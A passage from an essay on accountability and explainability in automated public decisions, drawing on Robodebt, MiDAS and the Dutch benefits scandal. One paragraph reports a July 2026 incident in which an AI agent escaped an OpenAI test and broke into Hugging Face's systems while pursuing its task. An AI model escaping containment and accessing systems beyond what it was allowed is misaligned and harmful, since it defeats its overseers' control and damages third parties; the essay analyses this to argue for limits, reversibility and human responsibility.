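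The two Australian settlements show how much records can matter. In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought incompetence was a more likely explanation. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new legal claim that officials had known about the illegality or recklessly ignored it. The second settlement, which covered this claim and more people, was almost five times as large as the first. The documents therefore don't explain the whole difference, but the new claim depended on them.

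#### A forum that wins and changes nothing

Good reasons and records aren't enough. The Australian tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The scheme continued, and everyone else kept receiving the same letters.

Bovens lists three purposes of public accountability: democratic control, preventing concentrations of power, and helping government to learn. The tribunal's rulings didn't achieve the third because they didn't change the scheme. Several recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) address this failure. Under these, the agency would identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to the attention of senior officials, and the tribunal's successor would publish important first-instance rulings. Officials who decide to leave legal advice in draft form would document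 why.

These changes are useful because automation makes it easier to correct a mistake repeated across many cases. If 500 officials each misread a rule in their own way, a court has to correct many different mistakes. Robodebt made the same mistake for hundreds of thousands of people, so a single ruling could have stopped nearly all the false debts if the government had obeyed it.

Accountability can also produce four kinds of remedy cited by Cranefield and Oren: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating for harm, and preventing a repeat. All three governments paid refunds or compensation, but it is harder to verify whether they have prevented a repeat. Australia accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It promised only to consider two of the most relevant recommendations,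 a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. His argument fits the evidence, since the minister's demand for savings came before the software.

### Transparency that doesn't help anyone judge

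An institution can disclose a lot without making its decisions easier to assess. The lender's full scoring formula, for example, didn't show whether its policy allowed the refusal.

Such disclosure lacks what the law professor Nicholas Caputo calls "scrutability". In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), he uses the word for how easily outsiders can understand an official action in order to oversee or contest it. They need to understand the reasons and evidence behind a decision and know which official or institution is responsible. Caputo regards scrutability as a precondition for accountability.

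More paperwork can make a decision harder to understand. Caputo describes a revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air that changed a single number. The revision took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page introduction. Each procedural requirement may have had a good purpose, but together they make it harder for an ordinary person to find the reason for the change.

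Experts also need a different kind of disclosure from the people a decision affects. The Royal Commission recommended giving the public a plain-language description of how an automated process works, and giving independent experts access to the business rules and algorithms. Robodebt needed both, because a recipient could have used the description to spot that the system had assumed steady work, and a welfare lawyer with access to the rules could have seen that they didn't match the statute.

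Some philosophers propose disclosing what a system is for, how its designers turned that goal into technical requirements, and how well it meets them. This doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works internally. Such disclosure would have required the government to publish an error rate for Robodebt's debts or admit that it didn't have one. That would have been a strong test of the scheme, but Buijsman notes that information about a whole system doesn't let people challenge the reasoning in their own cases.

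Caputo proposes something similar for US agencies. Each AI system would have a file recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions, and courts would give more weight to decisions made with properly audited systems. One audit could support many decisions, which might reduce paperwork. But a court could treat a good average score as a reason to look less closely at an individual complaint.

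### Whose values a system follows

Value alignment means making an AI system act in line with human values or intentions. As with any norm, someone has to state those values precisely before anyone can test whether the system follows them.

Robodebt had an unstated norm that recipients should bear the risk of incomplete records. When tax data and fortnightly reports seemed to conflict, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If the government had adopted the written norm "we must have evidence of a debt before we demand payment", a tester could have applied it to a sample of cases, and every debt based only on averaging would have failed.

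AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) traces the scheme to a political culture of viewing welfare recipients as potential cheats, and concludes that even simple automated systems can contain prejudice. The software did roughly what the people who commissioned it wanted, so in one sense it was well aligned with its owners, but it was badly aligned with the statute and with the interests of the people it assessed. Calling a system "aligned" is therefore informative only if we also say whose values it follows and what entitles those people to decide.

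#### Value choices that look technical

In a machine-learning model, value choices can be even harder to notice. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit applications, 200 of them fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the honest ones:

```
fraudulent and flagged:   0.80 * 200    = 160
honest and flagged:       0.05 * 9,800  = 490
```

About three-quarters of the flagged families are honest. A higher cut-off would flag fewer of them but miss more fraud. The engineer who sets the cut-off therefore determines how many honest families the agency will investigate for each fraud it catches. People disagree about what that number should be, so a minister or parliament should make the choice openly. The Dutch model's use of nationality was another such choice, because somebody had to decide that it was an acceptable sign of risk.

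A parent who received an explanation of their score still wouldn't learn that the agency was willing to investigate three honest families for every fraudulent one.

#### Who answers for an aligned model

Even a system with good values will sometimes fail. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves well, from accountability, which concerns what happens when it doesn't. An official who falsifies a file risks losing their job, but a model has no job to lose. Engineers who change a model after a mistake are repairing it, not holding it to account.

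When a model fails, the people and organisations around it bear the consequences. DeBardeleben wants them to prepare for failures by limiting what the system can do, keeping evidence and making its actions reversible. The process that proposes an action shouldn't also be the only one to approve and audit it. MiDAS broke this rule by identifying a discrepancy, classifying it as fraud and issuing the penalty by itself.

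DeBardeleben uses the example of the July 2026 incident in which an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that, on the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing the task it had been given. Saying that it "went rogue" draws attention away from the people who set the task, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed.

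The contrast between people and machines may be a little too favourable to people. DeBardeleben acknowledges that the fear of consequences is often a weak restraint. It deters people only if they expect to be found out. The officials who ran Robodebt, for example, had careers to protect, but they kept the scheme going for more than four years despite legal advice against it.

### Is proven reliability enough?

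The philosophers Alex London, Juan Durán, Karin Jongsma and Maya Krishnan hold that an institution can be justified in using a system that nobody can explain if there is good evidence that it is reliable. On this view, the three scandals would not rule out using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions. Buijsman summarises the view before criticising it.

London argues from medicine, where doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and an opaque model finds 900 of them while an explainable one finds 850. Choosing the explainable model would leave 50 more people undiagnosed. London thinks doctors shouldn't accept that harm for the sake of an explanation, especially when no one understands the disease well enough to provide a good one.

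Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability requires sound methods, proper maintenance and expert knowledge that connects the output to the decision, as well as a high test score. A program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it did well on a test set, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

Krishnan considers three reasons for wanting explanations. The first is that decision-makers need grounds for believing an output, and she replies that a reliable process provides those grounds. The second is to detect discrimination, which she thinks people can do by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is to help people combine their own judgement with a model's, and she thinks it is enough for them to know which features the model considered.

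The scandals are weaker evidence against these arguments than one might expect. Nobody had shown that MiDAS or Robodebt was reliable, and both would have failed a proper test, so anyone who took the reliability requirement seriously would have stopped them. According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Commission concluded that averaging, as the government used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law.

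The Dutch case is harder to reconcile with this view. Even if a model had perfectly identified the parents with a missing €200, the tax authority would still have been wrong to demand €10,000 from each of them.

#### The reply from outcomes

Buijsman argues that explanations would often be necessary even if only outcomes mattered. His first reason is that people can make poor decisions even when they use an accurate system, although the experiments he cites give mixed evidence that explanations fix this.

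His second reason is that explanations help correct mistakes. Someone who agrees with all the facts in their file may still think the institution drew the wrong conclusion, and they need to know its reasoning to challenge that conclusion. The institution also benefits from knowing why an error happened, because otherwise it may correct one decision and repeat the mistake in the next.

Some faults are easy to diagnose without an explanation. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess that the moon's shape and colour had caused the error. Subtler faults are harder to diagnose without one. Buijsman concedes that even a good diagnosis may not lead to a precise repair, because the usual remedy is to retrain the model on different data.

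He also questions how often London's choice between accuracy and explanation arises. Several studies have found no clear trade-off between the two. If an explainable model finds the same 900 patients, the hospital has no reason to prefer the opaque one.

These are good reasons to prefer explainable systems, but they don't completely refute the reliability view. Buijsman himself accepts that if people using an opaque system still get better results, after accounting for misuse and uncorrected mistakes, then outcomes give no reason to object to it. A trial of the whole process could show whether this is true at a particular hospital or agency.

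#### Self-advocacy and legitimacy

Other arguments don't depend on outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which means being able to use a system of rules to pursue their own goals and to hold others to account for mistakes. Suppose two benefit offices have the same refusal and error rates, but only one tells claimants what it considers and why it refused them. Claimants at the other office are worse off because they can't plan around the rules or argue their case.

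Seth Lazar argues that an institution exercises power over people when it uses AI to decide what they may have. In a democracy, he argues, that power needs to be legitimate as well as beneficial, and people should be able to understand and resist it. In his view, good results are not enough if the institution never has to explain itself.

Both arguments are strongest for public bodies, whose decisions people can rarely avoid. They are weaker for a scan that a patient has chosen to have, where the patient mainly wants the result to be right. Neither argument shows that the explanation has to come from the model. Babic and colleagues hold that people need a justification instead, and Buijsman offers another alternative.

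#### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman proposes that people must be able to explain the final decision, even if an opaque model contributed to it. Current methods can't explain complex models well enough, so he recommends giving those models jobs in which the final decision doesn't rest on their output. He gives three examples:

- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. Doctors then decide from the test results, which they understand.
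- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently. If either suspects cancer, the patient has further tests.
- A health insurer's system approves straightforward claims automatically. Employees assess the rest without AI assistance and can explain any rejection.

The proposal would have prevented much of the harm from MiDAS, because an official who had to explain a finding of fraud would have needed evidence of intent. It could also work for the refused loan. The lender's model could approve applicants with high scores, and loan officers could compare the other applicants' files with the policy without seeing their scores. The officers would have found no ground for refusing this applicant.

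However, the Dutch tax authority also used a model to select cases and left the decisions to people. Its staff knew that a selected application was supposedly risky, and that knowledge can influence how a person reads an ambiguous file. The insurer's employees, by contrast, are told only that a claim is complicated and needs human attention. To keep human decisions independent of the model's selection, an agency could mix in randomly chosen files so that reviewers can't assume a selected file is suspicious.

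Selection can be unfair even when every final decision is sound. If a model sends 30% of one group's claims for review and 5% of another's, the first group waits longer and provides more documents. A claimant who asks why they were selected needs an explanation of the model, which the employee can't give. Similarly, in the screening example, a patient whom only the AI flagged will get an explanation of her diagnosis but perhaps not of why she was called back. Institutions using this design should therefore test for unfairness in who gets selected as well as in who gets refused.

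Relying on proven reliability is easiest to justify when a later test can confirm the output, the person affected wants the same thing as the institution, and a mistake is easy to reverse. Cancer screening comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because a biopsy can show whether the suspicion was right. Buijsman's requirement is more convincing when an institution takes something away from a person or accuses them of wrongdoing, because whether that is right depends on a norm as well as a prediction. Fraud investigations meet none of the three conditions. The agency wants its money back, the claimant wants to keep it, and often the only way to discover that an accusation was false is to let the claimant answer it.
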